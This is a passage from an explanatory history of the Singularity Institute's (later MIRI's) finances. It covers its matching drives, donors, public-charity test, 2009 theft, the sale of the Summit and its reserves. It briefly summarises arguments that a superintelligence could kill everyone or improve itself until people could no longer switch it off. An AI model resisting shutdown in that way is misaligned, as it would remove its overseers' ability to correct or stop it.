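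Apart from the theology, Yudkowsky and Thiel disagree about which danger is greater. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, so he accepts an international body strong enough to prevent anyone from building one. Thiel is more afraid of such a body than of superintelligence. His own example of nuclear power shows how difficult the choice is. He told Rogan that fear of the bomb had helped to hold technology back for 50 years, but also that without the slowdown the whole world might have blown up.

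Gizmodo offers a less flattering explanation, that what Thiel calls evil always turns out to threaten his business interests. He had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind. But he made the DeepMind investment while he was still supporting MIRI, so a financial interest in AI did not by itself make him stop giving.

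## Small donors and matching challenges

After a small fellowship drive in 2004, the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, ran ten larger appeals between December 2005 and the end of 2013. In nine of them, richer supporters promised to match other people's donations up to a limit. Thiel backed the first, second and last. Other backers provided the matching money for the rest, with nineteen sharing the cost in summer 2011.

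| Dates | Backers | Matching money on offer | Result | Number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 | Met, $200,000 in all | – |
| From 10 May 2007 | Thiel and others | $400,000 | Missed | – |
| 23 December 2009 to 28 February 2010 | Evans and four others | $100,000 | Met, $200,000 in all | – |
| 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | Tallinn and Evans | $125,000 | Met, $250,000 in all | – |
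| Summer 2011, to 31 August | Nineteen named backers | $125,000 | – | – |
| 27 December 2011 to 20 February 2012 | None | None (goal of $100,000) | $143,048.84 | 101 |
| Summer 2012, to 31 July | – | $150,000 | Met, according to a donor | – |
| 6 December 2012 to 20 January 2013 | "Several major donors" | $115,000 | Met, $230,000 in all | – |
| Summer 2013, to 15 August | Tallinn, Merritt, Schwall and Andreev | $200,000 | Met, $400,000 in all | "Dozens" |
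| December 2013 (deadline 15 January 2014) | Thiel | $250,000 | Met three weeks early | Ten new large donors, others not counted |

A dash means the figure is unknown. The totals include the backers' money, so they overstate what the wider public gave. For example, half of the $250,000 reported in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) came from the two backers.

Thiel also offered to match gifts at a dinner in December 2010, where eight unusual nonprofits, including the institute, presented their work to wealthy guests. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, his foundation would match each guest's gifts made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that about 200 people attended, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 from the foundation this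 way. The actual amount is unknown. The offer overlapped with the first eleven days of the Tallinn–Evans drive, so some guests may have had the same gift matched twice.

### The shortfall of 2007

The first drive went well. According to Wikipedia, the institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, a second research fellow and the first Singularity Summit. It then tried to raise four times as much, $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) dates the announcement of this challenge to 10 May 2007. The institute released a ten-minute promotional video with it.

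*A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, lists Thiel's terms. He pledged $200,000 in matching funds and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge in the first 45 days. The institute usually named its drives after the matching money, so the $400,000 was probably what Thiel and the other backers offered, and the public would have needed to give the same amount to claim it all. Donors had to give $200,000 by late June to earn the bonus, which required more than two and a half times the daily pace of the first drive.

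There is little evidence of how much the drive raised. On LessWrong in 2011, one person thought it had not reached half its target by the deadline, and another remembered a figure of about $270,000. They could both be right if the $270,000 included matching money, since the full target would then have been $800,000. But Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, so either some of their money was not part of the drive or the remembered figure is too low. Thiel's recorded gift for 2007 was $75,000 less than he had offered, which also suggests that the drive fell short.

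The institute had too few donors for a drive of this size. One donor had expected it to live on small gifts from futurism enthusiasts and was surprised by how much it relied on large ones (*SIAI*). The institute was also competing for a limited pool of supporters. Fight Aging! noted that the institute shared major donors and volunteers with the Methuselah Foundation, which had already signed up 138 people and organisations to its own donors' club.

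One LessWrong commenter guessed that Thiel had used the challenge to judge popular support, and that its failure had reduced his later giving. That is possible for 2008 and 2009, for which his gifts are unknown, but in 2010 he gave twice as much as in 2007. The institute became more cautious, waiting more than two and a half years before its next matching drive and lowering the ceiling back to $100,000. By then it had LessWrong, which started in 2009 and gave it a large audience of potential small donors.

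### From one backer to nineteen

Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik provided the matching money for the next drive, according to MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009). Joachim and Evans had been donors since at least 2004, and Nelson and Jonsson had each written a conference paper with the institute's researchers in 2009. Evans also backed the two drives after that. By December 2010 he was running Quinly, a mobile app start-up.

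For summer 2011 the institute named nineteen backers, counting one married couple as one. Their average share of the $125,000 was about $6,600, though one person put in $1,100. They included Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel; a start-up called Quixey; and Louie Helm, who worked on the institute's fundraising. Another was "Clippy", a LessWrong user who posted in character as an AI that wants to make paperclips.

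Zahra and Cartmell were also on the list, four years after their gifts of $123,000 and $75,000. Rick Schwall was on it too, two years before his earliest date in the table of large contributors. These donors could give thousands of dollars repeatedly, and some occasionally gave much more. The institute could lose any one of them without losing the whole match, which was hardly true of Thiel in 2006.

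In summer 2013, MIRI went back to four of its larger backers, who put up an average of $50,000 each (MIRI 2013). The drive nearly missed its target. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), staff posted on Facebook at 8.45 on the last evening, a few hours before the deadline, that they still needed $555. Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

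### Small givers on LessWrong

Most of what is known about small donors comes from LessWrong threads, where readers announced their gifts and encouraged one another. These donors were more committed than most, and probably more willing to talk about their giving. Early in the Tallinn–Evans drive, a commenter on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* noticed that the gifts mentioned in the thread came to about $6,700 of the $8,500 raised so far, or almost four-fifths. At that point the drive had raised only 7 per cent of its target.

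Some small donors gave a great deal relative to their means. In *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a thread from February 2010, one reader reported giving 22.5 per cent of that year's gross income to the institute, most of it during the drive. A reader in India gave $500, about 3 per cent of a year's income after tax, which implies an after-tax income of roughly $17,000. Another reader cut back on personal spending for several months to give $500. During the Tallinn–Evans drive, someone gave away everything in their bank account. When other readers asked how they would cope with an emergency, the donor replied that they still had bonds to sell, and family and friends who would help.

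Small gifts raised little money. The February thread was an appeal to readers who had not yet given, posted when the 2010 drive was $11,840 short of its goal. Its running tally reached 45 donors and $4,500, an average of $100 each. Larger gifts, or gifts from people who did not follow the thread, must have covered most of the $11,840.

The 2010 drive also gave donors an unusual say in how the institute used their money. They could choose a grant proposal from a list, and the institute promised to carry out any fully funded project. According to *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering, anyone giving at least $1,000 could discuss a new topic with Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers. The post suggested that utilitarians might commission a study of which computations count as suffering.

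Few donors took up the offer to earmark their gifts. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) confirms that the drive reached $100,000, and according to the February thread, $78,455 of that went to the general fund. The donor in India chose not to earmark, saying the institute was a better judge of where to put the money. Earmarked gifts fully funded only two papers.

Donors who did choose a project had reason to be disappointed. A researcher at the institute later wrote on LessWrong that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish the papers. Several appeared late or in a different form. An outside author never delivered a paper on philanthropy and AI risk, and the person who took it over had not finished it either. The institute's planned system for reporting progress to donors also largely failed.

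General gifts helped pay for staff, the Summit and the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought students and young researchers to California for a few months. Staff told GiveWell (2011) that the programme cost about $15,000 a month, so the $200,000 from the 2010 drive would have covered it for just over a year.

The 2011–12 winter drive is the only one with an exact number of donors. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reports $143,048.84 from 101 people, an average of $1,416. The typical gift was probably much smaller, because a few large gifts can raise an average a lot. The drive started slowly, and the institute posted an appeal titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. One reader responded by emptying an "altruism chip jar" and giving $1,850. Another, who was sympathetic, thought the appeal undersold the institute because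 its list of plans began with the next Summit, which already covered its own costs and so wouldn't benefit from an extra gift.

The institute raised very little from the public outside this community. In a comment on the tax review, *SIAI An Examination*, Helm complained that the institute's page on Causes, a Facebook fundraising service, was stuck at $9,606.01. This made it roughly the 350th most popular cause there, behind an art foundation for children in Jacmel, Haiti.

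### The public support test

Small gifts also had a legal value beyond the money they brought in. In summer 2011 a representative of the institute told LessWrong readers that it was running short of public support, and that small gifts would let it accept more from its major supporters without endangering its status as a public charity.

The IRS applied essentially the same test in 2011 as it does today. It adds up a charity's support over five years, the current one and the four before. Total support includes gifts, grants and investment income. It leaves out income from the charity's own activities, such as tickets for the Summit. The IRS then works out how much of the total counts as public:

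- Each donor's gifts count only up to 2 per cent of total support, and the IRS treats close relatives as one donor.
- Money from governments and most other public charities counts in full.
- A charity passes automatically if public support is at least one third of the total. Between 10 per cent and one third, it can still pass if it shows that it is organised to attract public support, for example through continuous fundraising and a representative board.

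The institute's explanation was accurate except for the period, which it gave as four years. That had been the rule until 2008.

Suppose a charity's total support over five years is $2,000,000. The limit for each donor is then $40,000. Four large donors gave a total of $1,500,000, each well over the limit, so only $160,000 of their money counts. Small donors gave the other $500,000, all of which counts. Public support is therefore $660,000, or 33.0 per cent of the total, just under one third.

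If one of the four large donors gave another $100,000, the charity would be further from passing. The limit would rise to $42,000, but public support would be $668,000 of $2,100,000, so the share would fall to 31.8 per cent. If small donors instead gave about $9,000 more, the charity would reach one third. With four large donors, small donors have to provide just over 25 per cent of the total, so for each dollar they give, the charity can take almost three dollars from the large donors and still pass.

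A charity that fails the test for two years running normally becomes a private foundation. In 2011, American donors could deduct cash gifts to a private foundation only up to 30 per cent of their income each year, compared with 50 per cent for gifts to a public charity. Other private foundations, such as Thiel's, would also have had to monitor how such a charity spent their grants.

If one person matches small gifts dollar for dollar, at least half of the money counts as public support. The share would normally have been higher in the summer 2011 drive, because a backer's gift of $6,600 would have been below the 2 per cent limit and counted in full. This may be one reason the institute recruited so many backers that summer, although it may also have struggled to find one person willing to put up the whole $125,000.

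### Three dollars for one

MIRI designed its last fundraising drive of the period to find new mid-sized donors. Under the published terms (MIRI 2013), Thiel would match ordinary gifts dollar for dollar. He would add three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. He would contribute at most $250,000 in total.

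A new donor who gave $4,999 brought in $4,999 from Thiel, while one who gave $5,000 brought in $15,000. MIRI made the $5,000 threshold easier to reach by counting six months of promised monthly gifts at once, so $834 a month was enough. It also accepted Bitcoin and Ripple, which had both recently risen sharply, at their value on the day of the gift.

Employers' matching donations counted as well. If a new donor gave $2,500, an employer could add $2,500 and Thiel $15,000, so that MIRI received $20,000, eight times the original gift. A commenter pointed out that the tax deduction made the ratio even higher. At a marginal tax rate of 35 per cent, the $2,500 gift cost the donor $1,625, and MIRI received about twelve times that.

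MIRI warned that it did not expect to use up Thiel's $250,000 unless many people took the three-to-one offer. But the drive ended around Christmas. *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) attributes this to ten new large donors, a number it calls unusually high. The last gift came from Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had also been saving money in a jar for good causes.

Under the drive's terms, ten new large donors each gave at least $5,000, counting any money from their employers. Together they gave at least $50,000, which Thiel matched with at least $150,000. That left at most $100,000 to match everyone else's gifts one to one. Donors other than Thiel, and their employers, can therefore have given at most $150,000, less than the $200,000 MIRI had raised from the public the previous summer. MIRI had accepted less money from the public in exchange for ten new donors who might give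 again. The drive's total, including Thiel's money, was at most $400,000, even though its matching fund was the largest since 2007.

### Would the money have come anyway?

The summer 2011 drive started an argument on LessWrong about whether matching makes any difference. A sceptic asked what the backers, most of them regular donors, would do with their money if nobody else gave. Unless the backers had a binding agreement to waste it on a party, the sceptic saw no reason why they would not give it to the institute afterwards.

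One backer replied with a plan and called it totally non-binding. If the drive met its target, the backer would give $1,100, which Microsoft would match. If it reached only 80 per cent, the backer would give 80 per cent of that sum and spend the rest on a party. Under this plan, another donor's dollar really would bring in two more, one from the backer and one from Microsoft. But the plan covered less than 1 per cent of the $125,000, and the backer wrote it down only after the sceptic's challenge.

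Another commenter defended matching with a small mathematical model. Suppose that a donor values giving at the cube root of what the charity receives, and values each dollar kept at 1. The commenter concluded that the donor would give $1 without a match and about $1.41 with one. These are the break-even points, where the donor is no better off than by giving nothing. The donor's best choice is the gift x that makes the gain as large as possible:

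- Without a match, the gain is x^(1/3) − x, which is greatest at x = 1/(3√3), or about 0.19.
- With a one-to-one match, the gain is (2x)^(1/3) − x, which is greatest at x = √2/(3√3), or about 0.27.

The match still raises the donor's gift by 41 per cent, so the commenter was right about the proportion. The charity receives 0.54 instead of 0.19, but only 0.08 of the increase comes from the donor. The other 0.27 comes from the backer and is a gain only if the backer would otherwise have kept it, which was the point in dispute.

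The result also depends heavily on the choice of a cube root. With a square root, the match doubles the donor's gift, and with a logarithm it has no effect. The model treats the charity as if it had only one donor. When someone gives $100 to an organisation that raises several hundred thousand dollars a year, the value of an extra dollar to the charity hardly falls as the gift grows.

GiveWell sided with the sceptics of matching challenges, arguing in a late 2011 blog post that the matching money would usually reach the charity anyway. It advised donors not to let a match affect where they gave.

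The institute's own drives offer some evidence of whether a backer's condition was real. A successful drive cannot show this, because the backer pays in full either way. But the 2007 drive failed, and Thiel apparently held back part of his offer, which suggests that he kept to his terms, though he may have paid the rest later. The condition seems to have been less strict in the winter of 2012–13. The original deadline was 5 January, but the Singularity Institute (2012) extended it to the 20th, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that donors then claimed the full $115,000. Since Thiel had given $250,000 before without such terms, MIRI might well have received his money the following winter without a drive.

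Donors gave $143,049 in 56 days in the winter of 2011–12, without a match, and $115,000 in 45 days in the winter of 2012–13, with one. Both work out at about $2,550 a day. The comparison is rough, because people who would have backed a match may have given as ordinary donors in 2011–12. If so, the match attracted more from everyone else than the totals suggest.

Field experiments can separate these effects because they randomly assign donors to different appeals. In the best-known one, described in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), the economists Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American nonprofit. Offering a match increased the share of people who gave by 22 per cent and the money raised per letter by 19 per cent. Matching each dollar with two or three dollars did no better than matching it with one.

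*Matched fundraising* (2011), by Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul, found that announcing a large donation drew bigger gifts than using it for matching. In their experiment with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, some letters said that a donor had already committed €60,000, and others offered to match gifts with that money. The average gift was €132 with the plain announcement, about €92 with a one-to-one match, and €74 when the letter mentioned no large donor. People may have taken the large gift as a sign that the project was good, and a match let them reach the same total while giving less themselves.

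Neither experiment tested an offer like MIRI's in 2013, which gave the higher matching rate only to newcomers who crossed a threshold. That offer clearly changed what some people did, at least for a time. Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, gave $5,000 and said he had borrowed it from his expected future gifts to MIRI. The match led him to give sooner, and MIRI may have received less from him later.

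When MIRI reached the limit of its match, the Center for Applied Rationality had raised only about $8,000 in its own drive, which was running at the same time. MIRI then advised undecided donors to support the centre, and one regular MIRI donor gave to the centre instead of MIRI that winter.

The most convincing matches were between individual readers. In one of the earlier drives, a LessWrong reader who had never made a significant donation offered to give $500 if someone else gave twice as much. Another reader replied that the offer had prompted an additional $1,000. The first reader then gave the $500, joking that it did not matter whether the reply was a bluff.

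## The Singularity Institute's accounts, its conference income and the 2009 theft

Besides donations, the Singularity Institute had income from its conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought in 17 to 30 per cent of its revenue each year from 2010 to 2012. It sold the conference in December 2012. In the table, the figures for 2010 to 2013 come from ProPublica. The earlier ones come from *SIAI*, the 2011 review of the institute's tax returns, and from Karnofsky's interview with its staff. Net assets are what the institute owned minus what it owed at the end of the year, and a dash marks an unknown figure.

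| Year | Revenue | Donations | Programme revenue | Spending | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | At least $133,000 | – | – | About $72,000 on programmes | $165,284 (or $95,105) |
| 2006 | – | – | – | Less than revenue | – |
| 2007 | – | At least $323,000 | Some | Less than revenue | – |
| 2008 | – | – | – | More than revenue | – |
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | – | Less than revenue | About $169,600 |
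| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |

The net assets for 2009 are an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 2010 surplus of $270,229 from the balance at the end of that year. The estimate is probably close, because the same method gives the exact balance for 2010 when applied to the 2011 figures and is off by only $2,000 and $5,609 for the next two years.

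The institute went back to the short tax form for 2008. The IRS let charities with receipts of up to $1 million use that form for that year, so the change does not mean that the institute's income had collapsed. *SIAI* attributes the year's deficit to the institute spending a surplus left over from 2007.

Donations to the institute fell by 12 per cent in 2011, and its revenue grew only because the Summit brought in $123,000 more than in 2010. Spending rose by almost half, and the institute finished the year with a deficit of $9,388.

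### Brandon Reinhart's reading of the returns

Brandon Reinhart, who wrote *SIAI*, had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of the institute's rationality training camps and was wondering whether to give more. He copied the figures from the returns into a spreadsheet and compared them with what he had expected.

He had expected, though not confidently, that the institute was losing money, but he found a surplus in every year except 2008. He concluded that he had also been wrong to think that the Summit lost money, that the institute was funded mainly by small donations, and that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000.

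Yudkowsky's reported pay for 2009 was $95,000. If, as he said, this included an extra month that the payroll company had paid early, his normal salary was about $87,700 a year. The return for 2010 would then have included only eleven months, or about $80,400. That is close to the $80,000 staff quoted to Karnofsky in February 2011, so they may have been using the 2010 payroll. Reinhart thought the pay reasonable, since Yudkowsky could have earned more as a software developer.

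Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged. He suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper, build up its savings, itemise the cost of its programmes and tell donors more about what its researchers were doing. He also recognised that tax returns could not show whether the research was any good, and recommended asking GiveWell how to find out.

He praised the institute for cutting its officers' pay while expanding its programmes, but executive pay rose from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011. He thought losing the Summit would harm the institute's mission. Before the end of that year, a buyer had approached the institute.

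### The theft

The institute reported a theft of $118,803 on its return for 2009. Readers pieced together some of the story in *SIAI Fundraising*, a LessWrong thread. One quoted an early crime report, dated 10 December, which listed a loss of $51,000 and an arrest for embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, emailed supporters about the theft that month. Another reader recalled the email saying, in essence, that the institute had trusted the person.

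These accounts do not explain how the institute discovered the theft. The sum on the tax return is more than twice the sum in the crime report, which suggests that the institute found more losses after the arrest.

The theft equalled 19 per cent of the institute's receipts for 2009 and a much larger share of its savings. Without it, the institute would have ended the year with about $288,000 instead of $169,600, assuming all the money was stolen that year. The remaining balance covered about three months of spending at the 2010 rate. The matching drive that opened on 23 December raised $200,000, but almost three-fifths of that only replaced what was stolen.

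When readers of *SIAI* asked what had changed, a commenter who knew something of the institute's affairs gave a partial answer. Board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. The board's membership had also changed a great deal and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, though the commenter did not say that the theft had caused this turnover. The institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter anyone else inside the organisation from stealing.

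Some readers found this inadequate. One asked for the police report and the suspect's contract, and suspected the institute of withholding information out of embarrassment. The same reader argued that the institute claimed to teach better thinking for ordinary life as well as for AI, and that losing more than $100,000 to such a common crime probably showed a failure of thinking. This is a fair criticism of the institute's management, though small charities with few staff are easy to steal from. The theft is not evidence about the quality of the institute's research.

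Another commenter worried that someone who could steal money could also steal dangerous AI code, and wanted the institute to be as secure as a laboratory that handles the most dangerous germs. Others replied that Yudkowsky's technical work was separate from the institute's other activities, and that people more often accused him of too much secrecy than too little. The institute was not building an AI at the time, so it had little such code to steal.

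Reinhart reported in 2011 that the institute was seeking restitution. Its later returns contain no obvious sign of a large recovery. The institute reported no miscellaneous revenue from 2010 to 2012 and only $3,079 in 2013. The unexplained increases in its net assets over those four years add up to $7,609. It could have recorded recovered money under another heading or received some after 2013.

The institute's bookkeeping improved slowly. MIRI says that in mid-2012 Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since late 2011, could not estimate what projects cost because nobody had been tracking the costs. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reports that during 2012 the institute built its first full donor database and began to record costs for each major project. In 2013 it also changed payroll companies, dropping the kind of system that had caused confusion over Yudkowsky's pay.

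The earliest outside report that MIRI lists on its accounts is an accountant's review for 2012. A review is less thorough than an audit, because the accountant mainly asks questions and looks for anything odd instead of testing individual transactions. The first audit it lists covers 2016. In 2013 MIRI held fewer board meetings and sent directors a monthly written update. This saved time, but bank transactions had been checked at the monthly meetings, so MIRI needed another way to check them.

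### Salaries and the Visiting Fellows

The clearest account of what donors were paying for comes from Karnofsky's interview in February 2011. The institute had four full-time employees:

| Employee | Role | Approximate salary |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Researcher | $36,000 |

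Yudkowsky was then writing two books on rationality, based on his online essays. Salamon was working with Carl Shulman, another researcher, to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. Vassar was planning a panel of scientists to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, which had little to do with AI. So only part of the payroll went directly to work on the theory of Friendly AI.

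The Visiting Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or about $180,000 over a full year. Jasen Murray, who ran it, and two researchers each received room, board and $1,500 a month. The other fellows received only room and board. The three stipends left about $10,500 a month for housing, food and other costs. The fellows were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, and some were working on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

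The four salaries and a full year of the programme come to $406,000, about four-fifths of the $500,000 that staff gave as the institute's yearly spending. The institute spent $644,669 in 2010, which is $144,669 more than the staff's figure. The Summit earned a similar amount that year, $158,891, so the staff may have left the conference out of their figure because its income covered its costs.

Staff also told Karnofsky that the Fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations. For that to be true of a full year, the programme would have had to prompt nearly $180,000 in donations. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in 2010, everyone else gave about $506,000 that year, so the programme would have prompted roughly a third of that. This is possible, since a few enthusiastic fellows with good jobs in technology could have given a lot. But the staff offered no figures, and someone keen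 enough to spend months living with the institute's researchers might well have donated anyway.

The programme's other benefits are easier to confirm. In January 2013, MIRI credited it with creating the institute's community in the San Francisco Bay Area and producing several staff members and supporters. The programme ended in its original form when the last group finished in March 2011, and the institute planned to replace it that summer with a camp teaching rationality.

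MIRI also credited Vassar with nearly doubling the institute's budget between 2009 and 2011. Revenue grew by only half over that period. Spending may have nearly doubled, but only if it was around $500,000 in 2009.

### Income from the Singularity Summit

According to Reinhart, the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. The institute had to pay for the early conferences from other income. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, almost a third of what the three largest donors gave that year. Reinhart also says the institute first reported programme revenue in 2007, all of it from the Summit, which does not quite fit with free admission and no sponsors.

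Some of the conference's partners were businesses that belonged to existing donors. *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* lists Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, and Cartmell Holdings among the partners, but doesn't show which partners paid. Several were nonprofits or magazines that may have helped only with publicity. Still, losing Thiel or Cartmell could have cost the institute some conference income as well as their donations.

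Reinhart said the Summit made a surplus for the first time in 2010. He did not yet have that year's return, so he must have relied on another source, perhaps the staff, who told Karnofsky that the conference was slightly profitable.

The Summit's income rose quickly after that, to 30 per cent of the institute's revenue in 2011. Most of the money went back into running the conference, so it contributed far less to the institute's other work than that share suggests. If the Summit had made a profit of 10 per cent in 2011, the institute would have gained about $28,000, less than the salary of its lowest-paid full-time employee. The conference may have made no profit once staff time is included. Willey organised it from 2010 to 2012, and her salary equalled almost a third of its income in 2010.

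A two-day ticket to the 2012 Summit cost $635 in early August, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), and the price was about to rise. The Summit's income that year equaled about 465 tickets at that price, though sponsors probably paid part of it and early buyers paid less.

MIRI reports that some supporters bought a conference ticket instead of donating, or donated less because they had bought one. But the conference could also attract new donors, which Reinhart considered one of its main financial benefits.

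A later survey suggests that few major donors first found MIRI through the Summit. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come into contact with it, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had come through Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong or Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote earlier, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction, so the Summit brought in at most about ten of them. However, MIRI ran the survey after selling the Summit, so the results leave out anyone who had liked the conference and stopped giving after the sale.

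### The sale to Singularity University

In late 2011, Singularity University, which runs courses on new technologies for business leaders and others, approached the institute about buying the Summit. The deal closed in December 2012. The two organisations were already connected through Ray Kurzweil, who had co-founded both the Summit and the university and was the university's chancellor.

The buyer also acquired the Singularity Institute's name and web address, singularity.org, as Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December. The institute agreed to help produce the Summit in some later years and to find a new name, so it became MIRI the following month. MIRI compared the sale to a successful exit, in which a start-up's founders sell their company, and gave Vassar most of the credit for building something worth buying.

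Neither side announced the price, but the institute's tax returns give some indication of it. The institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after reporting none in 2010 or 2011. These figures are gains after deducting the recorded value of whatever was sold, which is why the same line is negative in some later years. The institute had built up the conference itself and probably gave it little or no value in its accounts, so the gain on selling it would have been close to the price.

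The 2012 figure is very likely money from the sale of the Summit, which closed that December. No other large asset sale is known for that year. If the figure is the whole price, Singularity University paid slightly more than one year of the conference's income for the Summit and the name together.

The 2013 figure is harder to explain. It could be a second payment for the Summit, which would bring the total to as much as $698,130, or it could include gains on donated assets such as cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP can account for only part of it. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold a quarter of the holding for $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it, so the gain was about $96,000, even if every sale took place in 2013. If MIRI instead counted the full $227,000 as a gain, almost $139,000 would still have come from something else. The rest could have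 come from bitcoin, donated shares or the Summit.

The most reasonable estimate of the price is therefore about $330,000 to $700,000. Either sum was large for the institute. At Yudkowsky's salary in early 2011, $330,000 would have paid a researcher for four years.

Most of the money from the sale went into the earmarked fund for Friendly AI researchers, so MIRI still asked for donations towards its other costs in that winter's matching drive. If the sale brought in $332,324 in 2012 and more than half went into the fund, MIRI had at most $586,000 of its year-end balance for everything else, or about five months of spending at the 2012 rate. The published totals do not separate the fund from other savings, so readers cannot tell from them when MIRI spent it.

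### Lower spending and larger reserves in 2013

MIRI spent $612,006 less in 2013 than the institute had spent in 2012, a fall of 47 per cent. Giving up the Summit probably explains almost half of the fall, since conference income dropped by about $294,000 and the conference's costs had roughly equalled its income. Another large part came from the separation of the Center for Applied Rationality, which had run five workshops in 2012 while some of its spending still went through the institute's accounts. Total pay fell by about $127,000, mostly among employees who were not executives. Some of that drop overlaps with the Summit savings, since Willey left when the institute sold the Summit.

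MIRI maintained its remaining work with roughly the same number of operations staff. It moved to a larger office in Berkeley and used more than 2,500 hours of contractors' time, equivalent to about one and a quarter full-time employees. More than 450 people had signed up on its volunteering site, but together they worked only about 25 hours a month.

Donations rose by 32 per cent in the same year, even though some people who had supported the institute for its rationality training now gave to the Center for Applied Rationality instead. Higher donations, lower spending and $365,806 from asset sales produced a surplus of just over $1 million. Donations alone were almost twice what MIRI spent in 2013.

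How long its savings would last depends on whether one compares them with the spending of the year just ended or with what the organisation spent next:

| End of year | Months covered at that year's spending | Months covered at the next year's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 3 |
| 2010 | 8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 5 | 4 |
| 2012 | 7 | 13 |
| 2013 | 30 | 23 |

Before 2013 the institute never had enough money to cover a full year at the rate it was then spending. At the end of 2011 it had enough for about four months of its 2012 spending, so a poor fundraising drive or the loss of a large donor could quickly have forced it to cut staff. The balance at the end of 2012 lasted longer than it otherwise would have because the institute had just shed its most expensive activities.

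At the end of 2013 MIRI had enough savings to cover about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. This gave it time to look for mathematicians and let it offer them jobs that did not depend on the next fundraising drive. But it planned to grow, and hoped to raise $1.7 million in the year from March 2014. If it had spent $1.7 million a year, its savings would have lasted only about a year.

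Some of the money may also have been in assets that could lose value. If McCaleb's gift arrived before the end of December, MIRI probably still held most of his XRP when the year ended. In 2014 MIRI reported a loss of $129,329 on asset sales, though ProPublica's figures do not show what it sold.

MIRI raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, but only because the 2013 total included McCaleb's gift, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Its spending rose to $947,787 in 2014, well below the $1.2 million that donors gave that year.

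## Jaan Tallinn's support and what he asked for

Jaan Tallinn studied physics in Estonia and became one of the founding engineers of Skype. eBay bought the company in 2005, and Tallinn sold his shares. He was looking for something new to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* dates his discovery of the essay to 2007. Tallinn wrote a program that collected Yudkowsky's writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and arranged them by date for his phone. He then spent most of a year reading them.

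When he had finished, he emailed Yudkowsky and offered to help. They met at a café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn understood both the concepts and the details, which he said was very rare. Tallinn then wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. The meeting probably took place in 2009, because Popular Science's winter 2018 issue places it nine years before a conference covered in that issue.

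Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind. The concern almost certainly came before the investment, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010.

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of the essay in 1996, at 17, some years before he changed his mind about superintelligence. In later posts on Overcoming Bias, he argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, until people could no longer switch it off. This argument did the most to persuade Tallinn. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the basic idea in 1965.

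The institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Tallinn had also spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. This was a sensible but weak check. Karnofsky had seen few decisive answers either, but he suggested this might be because the people best placed to give them were ignoring the institute. The staff also had an interest in presenting the search favorably, and they did not say whom Tallinn had asked.

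### Gifts up to 2013

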